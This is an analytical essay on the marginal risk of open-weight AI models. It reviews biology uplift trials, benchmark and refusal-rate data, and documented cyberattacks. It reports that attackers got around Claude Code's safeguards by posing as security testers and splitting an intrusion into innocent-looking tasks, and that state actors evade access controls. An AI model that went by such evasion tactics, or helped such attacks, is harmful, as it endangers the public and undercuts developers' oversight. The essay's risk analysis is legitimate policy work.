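In three of the trials, participants wrote plans or worked at a computer. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little biology experience difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Reflection AI, which published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, gave people without scientific education five hours to plan how to recreate a pandemic virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

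The other three trials took place in laboratories. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no experience of laboratory biology to complete a common three-day procedure. Anthropic ran a small trial of its own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which lasted eight weeks and used five safe tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

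The results for Anthropic's two trials in the table come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, written plan | 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Internet only | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
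| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | Several, mid-2025 | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Reflection AI, written plan | 20 | Beam and Kimi K3 (2026) | Each other | Average score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | 10 | o1 (late 2024) | Internet only | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Anthropic, laboratory | 8 | A Claude model | A control group | No evidence of uplift |
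| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 | Several, mid-2025 | Internet only | 5.2% finished the main tasks, against 6.6% |

### Written work: clear uplift

For written and computer work, the finding that models give little or no uplift over search no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the uplift has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.9 times, so chance is unlikely to explain it. They had expert results for four of their eight sets of tasks, and on three of those, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

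The novices still got most answers wrong. They answered about 5% correctly without models and 17% with them, according to *Novice Uplift?* on the blog thinkingaides. The ratio of 4.16 comes from a statistical model, so it does not match those raw figures exactly. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that novices could get more help as they learn to use them. The design also had weaknesses. The study could not hide from participants whether they had a chatbot, so they knew whether they were expected to do well, and some had already tested language models.

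Anthropic's trial suggests the same, although its ratios are imprecise because each group had only eight to ten people. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that people did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The stronger of the two models in the table also helped more than the weaker one, as one would expect if uplift grows with ability.

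Reflection AI's trial is the only one of the six to test open-weight models, but it had no internet-only group, so it cannot measure uplift over search. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, which accounts for most of the difference between the two groups' averages.

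Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but ten people per group are too few to support that conclusion. If one of the ten gets a high score, the true rate of high scores could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Someone worried about rare but capable attackers would want to know whether the participant who scored 56 could have scored as high with a search engine.

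### Laboratory work: no clear uplift yet

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. By the usual approximation, the result is compatible with model access lowering the completion rate by about 10 percentage points, raising it by about 7, or anything in between.

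That upper limit matters because Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, had earlier estimated the danger if a trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The models of mid-2025 do not seem to have helped that much, even though the tasks were easier than actually making a virus, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

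Smaller effects remain possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity and virology. They were also too optimistic about novices, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish.

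The results showed signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the model group than in the internet group reached the step. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. In an analysis combining all five tasks, the model group's estimated success rate was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

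The Los Alamos pilot is too small to add much. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as three against one about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden a real effect. The paper gives the internet group's total after second attempts as three of five, but also reports that only two had finished.

People disagree about why strong test scores did not lead to success in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. One explanation is that experiments depend on "tacit knowledge", the skill people gain by practice. Consistent with this, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

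The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. That raises the success rate to 41%, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

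The people who chose the right materials may also have been more able, so better advice might not bring everyone else up to 41%. Still, choosing the materials required no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect trials of newer models to find more uplift. By December 2026 the trial's models were more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the best current models.

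### Developers begin to guard closed models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes programs that screen conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, limits on access, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

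Anthropic later called the decision precautionary, explaining that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic restricted its own model because it lacked evidence of safety, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had wanted evidence of added risk before governments imposed heavy burdens on open developers.

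Amodei told senators in July 2023 that AI might supply all the missing pieces for a biological attack within two to three years. His company, Anthropic, acted 22 months later. Because the same company made both judgements, the second does not independently confirm the forecast. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also questioned whether AI labs' biorisk tests measure the danger to the public at all.

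The new protections also aimed to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights and running it without the filters.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025, and in December described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. By mid-2026, according to gentic.news, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons, though not new kinds. These are the companies' own judgements, and they may rest on the work of only a few people. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the later Mythos 5.1 could not help design new weapons, and noted that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts.

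### Why this changes the case for open release

By the earlier arithmetic, the risk an open release adds depends on how strong closed models' safeguards are and how much more the model helps than search does. If it helps no more than search, releasing it adds no risk, however well closed models are guarded. The evidence on Llama 2 could fairly be read that way. But if closed models do help more than search, and their developers block most of the people who would misuse them, an equally capable open model gives those people the help they were denied. The comparison that favoured openness in 2024 can then support restriction.

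How much a marginal-risk comparison favours restricting open models depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. In mid-2025 those safeguards were weak against questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Almost 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting such information from the models. Anthropic has since tightened its limits. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the system switches users to an older model for a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. The tighter limits probably stop more attackers, but they also give legitimate biologists a reason to want open models.

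Determined users still get past developers' access controls. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote the company's view that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic cautioned that the cases did not show an imminent threat. It found these users and cut them off, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

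### How close the open models are

Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute more recently put the gap in hacking at 4 to 7 months. In biology, OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than 4 months after o3 came out.

If open models lag by 4 to 12 months, one as capable as Claude Opus 4 would have appeared between September 2025 and May 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but test scores from late 2026 are consistent with it. Reflection AI gave Beam and 12 other open models four sets of biology questions.

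| Questions | Expert reference score | Best open model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) | 49% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) | 38% |
| Practical virology | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 61% |

The expert scores are rough guides, because most of the experts answered only questions in their own fields. Zhang and colleagues used versions of the same four tests in their trial. If closed models from mid-2025 made novices about four times as accurate on such questions, the best open models of late 2026 can probably have a similar effect. It is as uncertain for open models as for closed ones whether they would help the same people in a laboratory.

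Many users would not need to remove the safeguards. Of 398 high-risk biology requests, the open model Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and gpt-oss 61%. None of the other ten models refused more than 36%.

Reflection AI judged that Beam's contribution to biological weapons was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Its policy rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. This is a reasonable conclusion under the NTIA's third condition, which discounts whatever published weights already allow. Beam scored highest on the pathogen questions, but by less than a percentage point.

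The developers of most of the other 12 models could have made the same argument when they published theirs. If open models have crossed a dangerous level, comparing models that are already available cannot identify which one crossed it first.

### Finding flaws and attacking computers

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection as low in 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to advanced tools and that the balance between attack and defence would hold as models improved. Two sets of discoveries in 2025 partly support them, because in both cases defenders had the tools first. By August, Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on its closed Gemini models, had found 20 flaws in widely used open-source software. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended the same month, automated systems found 18 real flaws besides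 those the organisers had planted. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given the teams access to models.

Attackers were using closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got around its safeguards by pretending to be security testers and dividing the operation into innocent-looking tasks. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

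The documented attacks that used open-weight models were less ambitious. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-incident response team reported malware that used Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through a commercial hosting service, although the attackers could have run the model privately. The following month the security company ESET found ransomware that ran gpt-oss on the attacker's own equipment, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers have found open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

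These cases suggest that attackers got more help from closed models than from open ones in 2025, but counts of known incidents tend to understate the use of open models. Anthropic could describe the attackers' methods in detail because it could read their conversations. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, investigators might have found the malware without learning that they had used a model.

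The open models of late 2026 are competent at routine hacking and less reliable at harder work. Reflection AI tested them on 50 private exercises from the security company Irregular, in which a model has to break into an isolated computer without human help. The two best open models solved 31. Models solved between one and six of the 14 hard exercises, and only one model solved the single expert-level exercise. The software connecting the models to the computers was not specialised for hacking, and better software could raise the scores. The exercises had no active defenders, which makes them easier than a real attack.

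The 2024 rating has therefore held up in a narrow sense. The best-documented discoveries came from closed models, and there is little public evidence that open models have found flaws attackers could not have found otherwise. But the total risk has grown, and the assumption of a stable balance looks weaker. Anthropic caught the espionage campaign in September 2025 and banned the accounts. If open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, a similar group could have run such a campaign with downloaded weights by spring 2026, and no company could have cut off its access.

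### Mass harm, and what its absence shows

Open-weight models have already contributed to large-scale harm, spread across many individual victims. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, according to Casper and colleagues. This continues the pattern that Kapoor and colleagues identified in 2024.

In early 2026 Transformer reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. In May an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, argued that many anticipated threats remained hypothetical. It said terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will have a cumulative effect on terrorism, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important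 uses.

This absence is evidence against the prediction that such attacks would come soon after the release of LLaMA or Llama 2. It is much weaker evidence about stronger models, because biological attacks were already very rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen in history.

At the rates Righetti estimated, even ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence of whether AI had raised the danger. Open models have probably had the relevant abilities for little more than a year, if they have them at all. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

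A better reason for reassurance is that many people already have the skills and do not use them to cause harm. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Motive therefore seems scarcer than ability. But if a model gives many more people the ability, even a very small share with a motive could matter. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about trained scientists with AI than about novices.

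The record is weaker still because an open model's role in an attack is hard to establish. A person who runs an open model at home has no account for a company to flag, so investigators would learn that the model was used only if they recovered the computer or the person confessed. Even then, they would have to judge whether the attacker could have done the same with a search engine or a closed model.

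The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In it, Stephen Casper and co-authors examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major terrorist attack that uses AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur.

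That prediction is easier to check than the warning in Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper, which named no date or level of capability. But a prediction about how an attack will happen can be tested only after an attack. Until then, trials and measurements of closed models' safeguards can provide more evidence than the incident record about whether an open release adds risk.
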